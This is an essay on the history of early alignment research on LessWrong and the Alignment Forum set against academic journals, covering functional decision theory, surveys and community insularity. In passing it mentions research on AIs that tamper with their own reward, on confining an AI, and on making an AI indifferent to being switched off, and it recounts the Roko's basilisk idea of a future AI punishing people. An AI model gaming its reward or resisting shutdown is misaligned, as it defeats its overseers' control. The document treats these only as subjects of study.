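Proponents of functional decision theory argue that its followers end up better off. In a puzzle from the philosopher Derek Parfit, you are dying in a desert, and a driver offers you a lift if you promise to pay $1,000 in the city. The driver detects lies with 99% accuracy, and being left behind costs you the equivalent of $1,000,000. Someone who will really pay loses $10,990 on average (0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000). Someone who will refuse once they are safe loses $990,000 on average. Causal and evidential decision theory both recommend refusing, while functional decision theory recommends paying.

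### Schwarz's objections

Schwarz recommended that the journal let Yudkowsky and Soares resubmit after major revisions. The editors rejected the paper because it had already been through one round of revisions and still had serious problems. Schwarz thinks the theory is wrong, but he says that this was not why he asked for major revisions, since he rarely finds published arguments convincing. He thought the paper made a significant point but was unclear, poorly situated in the literature, and lacking support for its main claims.

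His most technical objection concerns impossible suppositions. If the theory recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem, then "the theory recommends taking both boxes" is mathematically false, like "2 + 2 = 5". To compare its options, the agent has to work out what would happen if this false statement were true. But in ordinary logic everything follows from a mathematical falsehood, so the closed box would both be empty and contain $1 million.

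Yudkowsky and Soares admit that the theory's "main drawback" is that it has no satisfactory account of such suppositions. They consider the difficulty technical rather than philosophical, since mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if a famous conjecture were false. But Dai had left the same gap in 2009, relying on an unexplained "mathematical intuition subroutine", and eight years of posts, workshops and papers had not closed it.

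Schwarz also disputed how Yudkowsky and Soares measure success. Suppose someone threatens to reveal a secret that would ruin you and asks for $1. Under functional decision theory, refusing can be the right choice, because people who would refuse rarely receive such threats. Schwarz called this advice insane, because you are already being blackmailed and can escape for $1. Paying leaves you better off from that moment on, although people who would never pay may do better over a lifetime. He did not think Yudkowsky and Soares had given a neutral reason to judge by lifetime results. He also thought evolution or an engineer could get most of the same benefits by giving a causal decision theorist some pride, or some concern for others.

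His complaints about the literature were more routine. He wrote that the paper mentioned neither Justin Fisher's "disposition-based decision theory" nor David Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement*, which he considered close to it. The version Yudkowsky and Soares put online does name a 1994 work by Gauthier as a forerunner, but it doesn't list Fisher beside it. He also found mistakes in what the paper said about rival theories. He doubted its claim that a well-known theorem of James Joyce's carries over to its own theory, because impossible suppositions violate the theorem's conditions.

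### The comments under the report

Defenders of the theory replied under Schwarz's post for years. One argued that the cases where the theory does badly could never occur with a perfect predictor. Schwarz answered that he had meant predictors who are extremely reliable but sometimes wrong.

Another wrote in 2022 that the theory does recommend paying a fallible blackmailer if the demand is small enough. A simple model shows that each side was partly right. Suppose the threat would cost you $100,000, the demand is $1, and the blackmailer threatens only people expected to pay but misjudges a fraction *e* of them. Someone who always refuses loses 100,000*e* dollars on average, and someone who always pays loses 1 − *e* dollars. Refusing is better only if *e* is below about 1 in 100,000. The theory therefore gives the ordinary advice to pay for most realistic blackmailers, but in some cases, as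 Schwarz insisted, it recommends accepting ruin rather than paying a dollar.

The same commenter compared thought experiments to the tests programmers run on their code and claimed that only functional decision theory passes them all. Schwarz replied that the theory was only a sketch, that someone has to decide what counts as passing, and that in his view it fails all the tests in his post. He added that the "hubris" of its defenders was one reason it wasn't catching on among philosophers, a criticism similar to Open Philanthropy's complaint about MIRI.

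The thread also raised a problem Schwarz had not expected. He had written that situations like Newcomb's problem practically never arise in a world like ours. A commenter described an aircraft with three identical autopilots that decide by majority vote. Each can reason that the other two will agree and that its own vote makes no difference. Schwarz turned this into a case with three human pilots, in which causal decision theory seemed to give the wrong advice, and called it perplexing and relatively easy to set up. The commenter was not defending functional decision theory, which they thought would crash the plane. Still, the exchange, which took place on an academic's blog, is a good example of what supporters of threads had hoped for.

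### What has appeared since

In 2020, eleven years after Dai's post, the *Journal of Philosophy*, a leading journal in the field, published "Cheating Death in Damascus", in which Soares and the philosopher Benjamin Levinstein defend the theory. This fits Schwarz's opinion that the first paper could have been published after enough revision, and it suggests that having a philosopher as co-author helped.

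Others have continued the technical work. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) compares the three theories by how they construct imaginary worlds, and holds that one should adopt whichever theory wins the most utility, the standard Schwarz disputed. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) examines whether causal decision theory could justify the policy that looks best in advance if agents changed their beliefs about which copy of themselves they might be. Its results mostly require the rest of the world to respond smoothly to changes in the agent's policy. Without this condition, there is a problem in which no reasonable version of the idea works.

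### Errors, clarity and relevance

The two reviews found different faults. The computer scientists reported serious errors in one of the three papers and often liked the writing, but most doubted that the results mattered. Schwarz granted that the paper on functional decision theory made a significant point, and objected mainly to how Yudkowsky and Soares explained and supported it. The difference comes partly from the disciplines. Computer scientists criticized slow algorithms in papers that weren't meant to be practical, while reviewers for a philosophy journal don't consider whether anyone could run a theory on a computer.

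Both reviews, like the earlier history of program equilibrium, are evidence against the idea that forum readers reliably notice overlooked precedents. They are weaker evidence about errors, because all the reviewers read papers, mostly by paid MIRI staff, and not the threads where people had first discussed such ideas. The reviews can't show whether a careless post contains more mistakes than a paper or whether its readers correct them within a day.

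The samples are also small, consisting of five published outside reviews of three papers and one referee's report on a fourth, with no ordinary academic papers for comparison. Schwarz notes that highly ranked philosophy journals accept fewer than 5% of submissions, so rejection is normal for professional philosophers too. To find out whether research from the forums was worse than usual, reviewers would have to judge a mixture of MIRI's papers and other people's without knowing which were which.

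## What counts, surveys and fieldwork show about output and insularity

The expert reviews covered only a few papers, nearly all by MIRI's staff, so they don't show how much research the forums produced or who took part in it. Muehlhauser and others tried to count the output, LessWrong's readers answered surveys, and a group of social scientists studied the community from outside. Critics say the group was insular, meaning its members mostly read, cited and recruited one another. Much of the evidence for this comes from after 2016, when the field was larger and had far more money, so it may not apply to the early years.

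### An index of original research

In 2012 Muehlhauser began an index of LessWrong posts that contained "significant original research", and he was still adding to it in January 2014. He left out hundreds of other posts that he said only summarized or repackaged books and journal articles. The index has 93 entries, some of which cover several posts or a whole series.

| Muehlhauser's heading | Entries | Share | Typical subjects |
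|---|---|---|---|
| Decision theory, AI architectures and mathematical logic | 44 | 47% | Updateless decision theory, Löb's theorem, agents that tamper with their own reward |
| Ethics | 20 | 22% | Moral uncertainty, tiny chances of enormous payoffs |
| AI risk strategy | 18 | 19% | Accuracy of past AI forecasts, arms races |
| General philosophy | 11 | 12% | Free will, reasoning about one's own existence |

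The biggest group covers much the same subjects as MIRI's 2014 agenda. Five entries are about confining an AI or limiting its effect on the world. None of Muehlhauser's descriptions mentions neural networks or an AI that learns from people's approval, which is how companies later trained their models.

Three people wrote or helped write 45 of the 93 entries. Armstrong worked on 29, Yudkowsky on 11 and Slepnev on 7, with two shared entries counted twice. Armstrong, the most productive author on the list, had a university job at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute.

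Muehlhauser mentions a later paper for only three entries. He was not trying to track publication, and at least one more followed, the 2014 paper on programs that cooperate. Still, counting only papers would have missed most of the list.

The total depends heavily on Muehlhauser's judgment. One reader asked how he decided what was original, since LessWrong and academia often used different words for the same thing and only an expert in both could recognize the overlap. The earlier history of program equilibrium shows that this risk was real. His rule against summaries also excluded Armstrong's post on making an AI indifferent to being switched off, because Armstrong had already described the idea in a report. That idea led to the research on corrigibility, which probably influenced later work more than most of the 93 entries did.

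The index also leaves out nearly everything people worked out in comments. In one small example from the index's own comments, a user claimed that scientists could use a significance level of 0.001 instead of 0.05 with less than 2.5 times as many subjects. (The significance level is how improbable a result must be, if there is no real effect, before scientists accept it as evidence of one.) Another user derived a factor of 2.23, and got 1.99 from statistical software for a slightly different test. Somebody then suggested, as a shortcut, that doubling the number of subjects should square the probability.

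Others objected that the shortcut doesn't work. A fair coin has about a 2.8% chance of giving at least 60 heads in 100 tosses. Squaring this gives about 0.08%, but the chance of at least 120 heads in 200 tosses is 0.28%. The comment with the shortcut now has a note pointing to the objections. Volunteer readers did catch this error, but in a comment thread, which no bibliography would record.

### Hours of discussion and a few papers

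Muehlhauser estimated in 2012 that people had spent hundreds of thousands of hours discussing AI risk on mailing lists, on forums and in person. LessWrong's reader survey from the same year makes his estimate plausible. The 1,105 people who answered the question spent an average of 19 minutes a day on the site, which adds up to about 128,000 hours a year, or the working time of some 64 full-time employees. But they spent most of that time reading, and much of what they read had nothing to do with AI.

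The formal output was small. The Singularity Institute's peer-reviewed work rose sharply in 2012, but from a very low level. Muehlhauser lists five working papers by its fellows and visitors from 2009 to 2011. Soares later wrote that MIRI had released only ten papers directly related to its technical agendas from January 2015 to March 2016, or about eight a year.

Soares gave this figure to a critic on the EA Forum who thought MIRI had published little for its budget. The critic also disliked the suggestion that Open Philanthropy's reviewers had failed to understand the work. The critic wrote that MIRI would seem "more like a mystical tradition than a research group" if a sympathetic adviser could spend over 100 hours on the work without being convinced.

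Soares conceded in reply that understanding the existing research took the equivalent of several university courses, and that there were no textbooks or curricula for learning it. He hoped to persuade a small group of researchers first and write better explanations with their help. A newcomer in 2016 therefore still had to learn much of the subject by talking to people who already knew it, as Muehlhauser's account of his three-hour conversation had suggested four years earlier.

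### What bibliometric studies leave out

Researchers who count publications usually search databases of journals and conferences. *AI safety* (Juric, Sandic and Brcic, 2020) counts papers from 1985 to 2019 found in Scopus, Web of Science and Google Scholar. It covers eleven subjects, including value alignment, interruptibility and fairness, and reports a significant increase in research since 2015.

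The searches were adjusted until about 90% of the results were relevant. This limits the number of irrelevant papers but does not measure how many relevant ones are missing. A search that found nine relevant papers and one irrelevant one would meet the standard even if it missed hundreds of other relevant papers.

The searches also found many papers that forum members would hardly have recognized as their kind of work. *Expert Systems with Applications* had the most technical papers of any journal, with 249, and common keywords included decision trees, fuzzy systems and genetic algorithms. Most of the growth came from research on explaining the outputs of machine learning systems, while interruptibility and other long-term problems received much less attention. The increase after 2015 is therefore very weak evidence about whether ideas from LessWrong were spreading.

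Juric and colleagues acknowledged that a considerable amount of interesting research never reaches peer-reviewed outlets and appears at best on preprint servers, and otherwise in blogs and their comments. They thought this made ideas harder to share and more likely to be reinvented. MIRI added to the problem by deciding, for security reasons, not to publish most of its later work.

Their list of earlier surveys includes Sotala and Yampolskiy's survey of responses to AI risk. Because it was a journal article, outsiders could find it by searching the databases, but they couldn't find the threads it summarized that way.

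Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022) included forum posts as well as papers in *Understanding AI alignment research*. They thought researchers used many different media to exchange ideas quickly, but that this made the field opaque and hard for young researchers to enter. If they are right, speed partly conflicted with openness, because anyone could read the public threads but would get little from them without knowing which of several thousand to read.

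A shorter version of the study, *A descriptive, not prescriptive, overview of current AI Alignment Research*, compares the two largest sources in the collection, the Alignment Forum and the preprint server arXiv. Posts on the Alignment Forum increased rapidly between 2012 and 2022, and a few researchers wrote a large share of them. The number of preprints seemed to fall in the last few years, but Kirchner and colleagues traced the fall to a fault in their data and corrected it.

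The first half of this period is hard to interpret because the Alignment Forum did not open until 2018. Its posts from 2012 to 2017 must have come from older sites, and whoever transferred them presumably chose the ones that still seemed important. This would make early output look lower and later growth look steeper than they were.

The forums mattered by the end of the period. *Unintentional AI safety research* cites a 2022 survey in which about half of the respondents called the Alignment Forum their main platform for sharing research. No comparable survey covers the years before 2016, when the proportion may have been higher because there were fewer alternatives.

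### Whom the early writers cited

Citations are the most direct evidence of insularity in the early years. Yudkowsky sincerely said in 2006 that he knew of no major works to cite, but Muehlhauser listed 34 works that *Creating Friendly AI* could have cited, 21 of them published between 1991 and 2001. The list includes Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard textbook on AI and the best-known textbook on reinforcement learning.

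Yudkowsky also invented terms for concepts that academics had already named. In *Creating Friendly AI* he wrote about "supergoals" and "subgoals" where philosophers would have written about final and instrumental goals, and he described goal systems without mentioning utility functions. A computer scientist reading the essay would have had trouble connecting it with anything familiar. In 2012 Muehlhauser thought Yudkowsky still had these habits in his independent writing.

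But part of the list supports Yudkowsky. Four items, three by I. J. Good and one by another author, were unknown to everyone at LessWrong, the Institute and the Future of Humanity Institute until Muehlhauser's research in 2012. Nobody could easily have found them in 2001, and few academics were citing them either. Academics in machine ethics had in turn mostly ignored self-improving AI, so a diligent author would have found related work but few direct answers.

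MIRI cited outsiders more often once it began to write formal papers. About 29% of the references in its 2014 agenda are to its own reports or to blog posts, a share that may or may not be high for a small specialty. Some of the rest are to close allies such as Bostrom. But readers of the agenda could at least see how its problems related to existing research, apparently because of the requirements of academic writing.

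### Who read LessWrong

The blogger Scott Alexander surveyed LessWrong's readers in the years when the site was most active, and got 1,090 responses in 2011 and 1,195 in 2012. He doubted that the surveys covered the whole community. Another user counted 1,390 people who had written at least ten comments on the site, but only about 600 of the 2012 respondents had ever commented, so that year's survey missed at least half of the regular commenters.

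| Use of LessWrong in 2012 | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Only read it | 46% |
| Commented but never posted | 30% |
| Posted, but only in the Discussion section | 14% |
| Posted in the main section | 9% |

The readers were alike in many ways. Their average age was 28, 89% were men, 85% were white, 41% were students, and about 38% worked in computing. The readership had become slightly more varied since 2009. By 2011, the share of women had roughly tripled, and the share of non-white readers had risen from 6% to just under 10%.

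Experts were scarcer. In 2012, 39 respondents worked in AI, 36 worked in philosophy, and 54 were academics who taught. So LessWrong had some of the specialists Dai relied on to spot good ideas, but a difficult post on decision theory needed one of a few dozen people to see it, and they might not visit that week.

They also agreed on questions that divide professional philosophers. On Newcomb's problem, 726 would take one box and 78 would take both, so 90% of those who chose an answer sided with Yudkowsky. Sixty-two percent supported consequentialism, the view that only an action's results make it right or wrong. Only 3% called themselves conservative.

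Alexander found that people who had been on LessWrong longer were more likely to accept the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, which Yudkowsky had defended in the Sequences. Respondents who could solve the Schrödinger equation, the basic equation of quantum mechanics, gave many worlds an average probability of 54.3%, compared with 51.3% for those who could not, a difference small enough to be chance. The site may have persuaded people, or those who disagreed may have left sooner. Either would produce a group that shared Yudkowsky's opinion on a subject few of its members could judge.

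Other answers suggest a less closed group. When asked which disaster was most likely to kill more than 90% of humanity before 2100, 13.5% chose unfriendly AI, fewer than chose an engineered pandemic (23%) or environmental collapse (14.5%). Even if the site promoted Yudkowsky's view of AI, it had not convinced most of its readers that AI was the greatest danger.

The shared reading Salamon wanted was also less common than its defenders supposed. Only 42% of respondents had read about three quarters or more of the Sequences, and 30% had read less than a quarter or none. One respondent described LessWrong as "Social skills philosophy and AI theorists on the same site, not noticing each other."

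New contributors mostly came from existing readers. About 75% of people who had posted in the main section had taken the previous year's survey, compared with about 25% of those who only read the site. Critics would predict this gap, but few people on any forum publish a long article in their first year. Newcomers found the site in several ways. About 22% had followed Yudkowsky and Hanson from Overcoming Bias, another 22% came through Yudkowsky's Harry Potter novel, and 23.5% through links on other blogs.

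The 2012 survey also tested whether LessWrong made people better at judging their own certainty, as its founders hoped. Respondents guessed the year of Thomas Bayes's birth, 1701, and gave their confidence that they were within 20 years. Of the 118 who were about 50% confident, only 17% were right. Alexander called the results "atrocious" and found that about 210 people with at least two years on the site and at least 100 karma did no better. The previous year's results had been fairly good, and one question about a date is a poor test. Still, the group could not use these results to argue that it reasoned well enough to do without outside checks.

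Some of the same traits persisted. *From paperclips to bombs* reports later figures showing that 63.9% of the site's users accept consequentialist ethics and 56.5% work in computing.

### Fieldwork on the AI safety community

Surveys reveal little about how people came to share what they have in common. Shazeda Ahmed, who researches the social effects of technology, and several co-authors took up this question in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024). They describe an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and its own ways of producing knowledge. They studied four places where this happens: web forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions.

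They argue that recruiting people and producing knowledge reinforce each other. In their example, the same community gives a student a question to work on, training, a career and an audience. The student joins a university group, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, follows the forums and chooses a job at an AI company. The student still reads the forums after work, and now has some influence over how the company thinks about AI.

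*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) draws on the study to discuss the community's shared jargon, its reliance on trust and reputation, and the risk that its members will all end up thinking alike. All three are familiar from the early forums, where people trusted names they knew and newcomers had to learn words such as "updateless". Jargon and trust also save time among people who already understand one another, so their presence in a group does not prove that its ideas are wrong.

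A community that relies on trust can be expected to check its results independently only rarely. Navaie looked for such checks in ten recent alignment papers and found no replication, outside audit or independent attempt to break the result in any of them, though nine discussed their limitations. With so small a sample, the true share of papers with such checks could be as high as 27.8% at 95% confidence (by Navaie's method, 3.84 / (*n* + 3.84) for *n* papers when none has a check). Independent checks are therefore probably uncommon, but without a similar count for ordinary machine learning papers, we can't tell whether habits from the forums are the cause.

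The fieldwork is mainly about the later community. Ahmed told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that she and her co-authors started their work because the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried began funding alignment research on a large scale in 2022. As a graduate student at Berkeley, she had noticed a tightly clustered group at AI events, and she wanted to know what would happen when it suddenly had money. Almost nobody in the decision theory threads of 2009 was there for a grant, which Dai thought was partly why those threads worked well.

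Some of her findings suggest a looser group than the word "insular" implies. Computer science professors took grants for a semester of research without looking into their funders' beliefs. Others wore clothing from the effective altruism movement and told her they did not agree with all the ideas but really liked the community.

Ahmed and colleagues deliberately left out parallel groups, such as AI ethics researchers, so they cannot say whether people in AI safety are more insular than people in other small fields. The paper appeared in a special issue whose contributors reviewed one another's work. One of the editors said that earlier referees had found some of the papers too negative, or thought they generalized too much about people. The editors saw this as pressure not to criticize the computing community. But having contributors review one another resembles what critics dislike about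 the forums, where sympathetic readers judge work that outsiders have rejected.

### The post deleted in 2010

The best-known case of censorship on LessWrong concerned an argument about decision theory. In July 2010 a user called Roko posted the idea that a future AI, built to help humanity, might have reason to punish people who had known it was possible but had not done enough to bring it about. The AI could not change the past, but people who foresaw the punishment might work harder to create the AI. The reasoning resembles that in Newcomb's problem, where a choice matters because somebody predicted it.

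Yudkowsky deleted the post, and the site banned discussion of the subject for about five years. The argument became known as Roko's basilisk, after the legendary creature that kills anyone who looks at it. Many outsiders concluded that LessWrong's members had believed the threat and panicked.

Yudkowsky later said he had never thought the argument was correct. He was angry that someone who apparently believed in a dangerous idea would publish it, and he thought such ideas could harm readers without being any use to them. That is a coherent reason for removing a post, but a poor one for such a long ban. Readers worried by the argument could no longer look for the refutation on the site. A fairly simple refutation follows from functional decision theory's reasoning about blackmail, which is that people who ignore such threats give nobody a reason to make them. The ban also made the post famous,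 so far more people read about it than would have seen the original.

The removal of Roko's post probably had little effect on research, since Slepnev and others posted their work on proof-searching agents over the next two months. The episode matters more as evidence of who had power. One person could remove an argument in his own field, and nobody on the site could overrule him. A journal editor can also reject a paper, but the author can then send it to another journal. Roko's readers could discuss the post elsewhere online, but not with most of the people who understood the theory behind it.

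### Votes and who stopped posting

Votes affected many more posts than deletion did. During LessWrong's decline, users discussed why people had stopped writing for it. One complained that even the most casual post was treated like an academic paper. Another said he had started posts but within an hour thought of so many possible criticisms that he lost heart and never returned to the drafts. A third said all of his votes in the previous month were positive because he now took his controversial opinions to Alexander's blog, where nobody could vote.

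One commenter thought the reason was that a downvote hurts most people more than an upvote pleases them. If it hurts three times as much, an author feels better on balance only when more than three quarters of the votes are positive. A post that 60% of voters like and 40% dislike has a positive score, but its author feels worse for having written it (0.6 − 3 × 0.4 = −0.6 per vote). Under these assumptions, people would stop posting anything that divides readers, including most new ideas, even when a majority wanted to read it.

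Others had little sympathy. One reply said the problem was that people were thin-skinned, and another warned that a site with only upvotes would have serious faults too. Academic referees also discourage authors, usually for longer and with less explanation. But they criticize a paper in private, while everyone on LessWrong could see a low score.

Defenders of the site can point out that anyone could register and comment, and that readers often rewarded critics. Karnofsky's much-upvoted attack on the Institute is the strongest example. A less friendly critic, commenting on Muehlhauser's history in 2012, wrote that Yudkowsky had never built a practical AI and was full of wrong intuitions about the subject. The critic also made the good technical point that an AI with more than 10¹⁰⁰⁰ possible actions cannot evaluate each one and choose the best. It has to work backward from its goal, using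 shortcuts, so it may behave very differently from the ideal agents people discussed on LessWrong.

Nobody removed the outsider's comments, and another user answered them at length. But the two soon moved on to whether pain works like a utility function and why animals faint, and never returned to what his objection meant for research on safe AI.

New users face more obstacles today than in 2010, when a newcomer could comment immediately and needed only 20 points to post. According to *From paperclips to bombs*, moderators now read every new user's first contribution before it appears, and users with more karma cast stronger votes. Critics who describe the site as a gatekeeper have a reasonable case today, but a weaker one for 2010.

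### How many academics would have listened

Forum authors also had a practical reason to write for one another, since hardly anyone else wanted to read them. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that academics long dismissed alignment as "very fringe", in the words of the machine learning researcher David Krueger.

The excuse holds better for some years and disciplines than for others. Before 2009 an author would have struggled to find an academic audience for work on machines far more capable than people. But academics published two books on machine ethics, in 2009 and 2011, and in 2010 the well-known philosopher David Chalmers published an article on the prospect of superhuman AI. The *Journal of Consciousness Studies* then devoted an issue to the subject. So philosophers were willing to read about it while LessWrong was at its busiest. Machine learning researchers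 took longer, and very little on the forums dealt with the systems those researchers were building.

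## How later academic and laboratory venues compare

By 2018 someone with a new idea about alignment could post it on LessWrong, upload it to the preprint server arXiv, submit it to a machine learning conference or, if they worked at one of a few companies, publish it on their employer's website. Many people did more than one of these. The table compares these venues, and traditional journals, with LessWrong in its early years.

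| Venue | Delay | Who may publish | Who checks | How authors get credit | What can stay hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LessWrong, 2009–2015 | None | Anyone with a little karma | Any reader who wants to | Dated post and votes, rarely citations | Work done privately |
| Journals | Months to years | Anyone the editors accept | A few assigned experts | Citations, jobs, promotion | Referees' reports, sometimes data |
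| Machine learning conferences | About four months at best | Anyone the reviewers accept | Assigned reviewers, often other authors | Citations, jobs, promotion | Sometimes data and code |
| arXiv | Usually days | Anyone whose work looks like research | Moderators, but not for correctness | Citations | Sometimes data and code |
| Alignment Forum | None for members, up to three days for others | 50 to 100 members, others with approval | Members and LessWrong readers | Dated post and votes, some citations | Work done privately |
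| Laboratories' own pages | Whenever the company decides | Staff and partners | Colleagues, then any reader | Authors' names and the company's reputation | Models, training data, methods, whole results |

Forums are the fastest venue, as Vance and Dai argued, but arXiv is nearly as fast and is older than LessWrong. An author who wants both speed and citations can get them by formatting the work as a paper and posting it to arXiv.

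Whether readers can check a result matters more than it did in 2009. Dai's post on updateless decision theory contained the whole argument, so a patient reader could check all of it. When a company reports how its model behaved, readers usually can't see the data the model learned from, so they have to take part of the result on trust, even if many of them comment.

### The Alignment Forum

The LessWrong team built the Alignment Forum to keep the speed of a forum while limiting who could write on it. According to EA Forum's *AI Alignment Forum*, it launched as a test version on 10 July 2018 and officially on 29 October. In *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum* (2018), LessWrong's lead developer, Oliver Habryka, wrote that a core goal was to make it easier for new people to start technical research. The team thought a journal or conference might once have been the best way to do this. *Welcome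 & FAQ!* (2021) explains that the team now preferred immediate publication and ratings from many readers, which it counted as a kind of peer review.

Between 50 and 100 members could post and comment directly on the Alignment Forum. They came from organizations such as MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind and the Future of Humanity Institute, or worked with people there. The site copied everything they wrote to LessWrong, where anyone could reply, and members could promote good LessWrong posts and comments to the Forum. Outsiders could read everything on the Forum the day it appeared, whereas they could not read or post to the private decision theory list.

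Before the launch, 34 invited users rated how much they wanted to read about different topics on a scale from 1 to 5. Theory of the kind MIRI published averaged 4.4, and experimental machine learning averaged 4.2.

The same 34 people predicted that together they would write roughly one post and three comments a day. By August 2021, several hundred contributors had written around 2,000 posts and 9,000 comments, or roughly two posts and nine comments a day. Posts averaged four or five comments each, but the comments were unevenly spread. *Promising posts on AF that have fallen through the cracks* asked readers to name important posts that had received little or no feedback, and predicted that the problem would get worse as the site grew. In *Reviews for the Alignment Forum*, Shimi, Collman and Perret tried reviewing posts to learn what peer review for alignment might look like.

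### Complaints about membership

In 2021 a researcher who had co-written a long post summarizing 70 papers on interpretability complained about being refused membership in the Alignment Forum. *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership standards* describes "a long and opaque process". The head of the team that ran the site explained that the application form was only a way to send in information, and that the team did not reply to it. Some of the membership requests had reached a moderator through Facebook, and he had treated them as a chat among friends. The team had considered the researcher's record and decided it was not yet strong enough.

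They also disagreed about whether the Forum was closed. The researcher had found it easier to get a safety paper into an AI conference than to get a post onto the Forum. The head of the team said that anyone could post on LessWrong, a site about rationality, and get a reply almost immediately, and that becoming a Forum member was more like becoming an editor than an author. He was probably right that submitting was easier than at most journals, but an academic who wanted to discuss a paper with the Forum's members first had to post it on LessWrong and hope that someone promoted it to the Forum.

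He also thought that explaining every rejection would take two or three full-time employees. By August 2021 the team had found a compromise that took less work. Nonmembers could submit posts directly to the Forum, and moderators promised a decision within three days, with at least one sentence of explanation for any rejection. Submitted posts appeared on LessWrong in the meantime.

Membership stayed very selective. Working on alignment professionally was not enough to qualify, and the number of members was still between 50 and 100. In *How does one get invited to the Alignment Forum*, a moderator told a user that the usual routes were writing LessWrong comments that members promoted, doing good alignment work under a name the moderator recognized, or attending certain events. The last two are much easier for people who already know the group, whereas early LessWrong had required only a little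 karma from newcomers.

In the 2021 exchange, the head of the team admitted that moderators might have a blind spot about interpretability, the research on making models understandable, because much of it appeared in ordinary computer science venues that they did not follow closely. Interpretability was by then becoming one of the main branches of the field. MIRI had similarly neglected neural networks. In both cases, people who judged research by what they already read were slow to recognize an important approach.

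### Should forum authors write papers?

In a 2023 LessWrong post, *Publish or perish*, David Krueger recounted several conversations with safety researchers outside universities and the big laboratories. He had urged them to submit their work to machine learning conferences. They answered that this was a lot of trouble and that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them. Krueger replied that they were missing strangers with useful expertise. When they said nobody had the time, he concluded that their funders should insist on work outsiders can read.

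Krueger added an explanation he called cynical, that unpublished research gives researchers a "moat" because newcomers have to come to them and more skilled people can't easily outdo them. Commenters found this implausible, because anyone can follow a link to a forum post while many journals charge for access. One suggested more simply that people exaggerate the drawbacks of academic writing because it is boring.

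But some people in machine learning struggled to understand public posts, which made the posts less useful to them. One commenter had shown LessWrong articles to people in the field. Some assumed that an author they had never heard of must be unknown for a reason, and others could not say whether an article was wrong because they were unsure what it meant. A machine learning researcher with an academic background also found research on LessWrong harder to read than papers, despite disliking how authors write papers to impress reviewers.

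The most detailed opposition came from someone who worked on both alignment and neuroscience. He divided a researcher's time among finding things out, explaining them to specialists and explaining them to everyone else. He thought that for some projects, getting a paper into a conference would cut the time left for the first two by half or more. He believed his posts had reached far more neuroscientists than papers would have. When he discussed a paper with its author, he sometimes learned that only the referees and the author's collaborators had read it closely before him.

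Another commenter replied that individual researchers underestimate the value of publishing because most of the benefit goes to other people. Suppose a paper takes a month longer to write than a post and saves each outsider who reads it two days. The extra month is worthwhile if 50 outsiders read the paper, because they save 100 days between them, but not if only five do, because they save just ten. The two commenters were therefore partly disagreeing about how many people read papers, which nobody in the thread had measured.

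arXiv looked like a compromise, since it avoids the wait for referees. Its moderators reject work that does not look like research, however, and commenters disagreed about how often this happened to alignment posts. One had turned two forum discussions into preprints and thought it worthwhile, but had rewritten and expanded both considerably. The discussion also returned to credit. A commenter warned that people could take ideas from LessWrong without much risk, because a post brings its author so little academic recognition. As with the 2014 papers on cooperating programs, authors of posts can also lose credit when nobody intends to take it from them.

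A similar argument arose over Hanson, who had written about 100 academic publications, two books and some 3,000 blog posts. One commenter was sure the posts would matter most, because hardly anyone Hanson had influenced could name his first paper on prediction markets. Hanson himself had warned that amateurs lose their early lead when they rely on informal conversation and the consensus of a small group of enthusiasts.

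### Academic taste and forum taste

A year later Steven Byrnes (2024), in *Some (problematic) aesthetics of what constitutes good work in academia*, argued that academics' unstated tastes distort what they work on. In his view, academics reward clever new ideas, fashionable topics and visible effort, whether or not the result is useful. In one of his examples, taken from an interview with Karnofsky, many journals rejected a review of the evidence on prison and crime that was more thorough than any before it. The review concluded that the United States could imprison fewer people with no expected effect on crime.

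Byrnes's favorite example of academic venues rewarding effort involved AIs that tamper with their own reward. Abram Demski of MIRI explained the idea in a couple of sentences of a 2018 blog post. A few months later, a group at DeepMind published a 36-page paper that made essentially the same point with diagrams and simulations. Byrnes accepted that the extra length added something, but nobody could have published Demski's sentences alone in a journal.

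Byrnes also gave the example of a 2020 paper by Rohin Shah, Stuart Russell and others, which he thought would have made a nice short post. Shah disagreed in the comments and explained why some of the effort in a paper is useful. He wrote that the main text would have been almost as long on a blog, and that without the appendices readers would have had to trust that the theorems were true. The group had also written working code because people did not believe the claim, and some still did not believe it afterward. Byrnes apologized and corrected his post.

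LessWrong readers also have unstated preferences. Byrnes had recently spent about a month of full-time work on two posts about social status, which received 71 and 36 points. Three posts that took him a few hours each received 57, 60 and 121. The quick posts scored higher on average, 79 points to 54, which Byrnes said was normal for him. He thought that a comprehensive literature review, which referees like, would lower a post's score. These are five posts by one author, but they fit the earlier evidence that volunteers are poor at finding precedents. People have little reason to search for earlier work when a site rewards them for entertaining posts.

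### A journal for alignment

Some researchers wanted formal review outside the existing venues. In *Review AI Alignment posts to help figure out how to make a proper AI Alignment review*, one of them explained that colleagues avoided conferences and journals because an answer within four months counted as fast, few reviewers knew the subject, and many put in little effort. The researcher imagined a journal that paid its reviewers, rejected unsuitable papers within a week, and finished a first review within two weeks.

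Shah doubted that more reviewing would help. He wrote that reviewers would have to think more clearly than the authors to fix confused work. Someone answered that reviewers only had to make different mistakes, and Shah conceded this. If an author and a reviewer each miss 40% of the errors, 16% get past both when their misses are independent, and 40% when they miss the same ones. Independent outsiders who understand the work are therefore especially valuable reviewers.

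Shah reviewed papers but usually sent his comments to the authors privately. Publishing a review would take perhaps ten times as much effort, because he would have to write for people with very different backgrounds and meet a higher standard. This is a reason to doubt that public threads contain most of the expert criticism a piece of work receives.

By 2026 people were building a journal close to the one the researcher had imagined. *An Alignment Journal* (April 2026) sets out a draft pay scale of $100 plus $20 a page for each review. The journal would double that amount for an excellent review and add $100 for each week it arrived before a four-week deadline. An excellent review of a 20-page paper, submitted two weeks early, would earn $1,200. One reviewer would get another $300 for writing a public summary of the paper's strengths and weaknesses. In a trial for the proceedings of a 2025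 conference, reviews and summaries cost about $850 a paper. Initial reviews arrived promptly, but reviewers were slower to answer the authors afterward.

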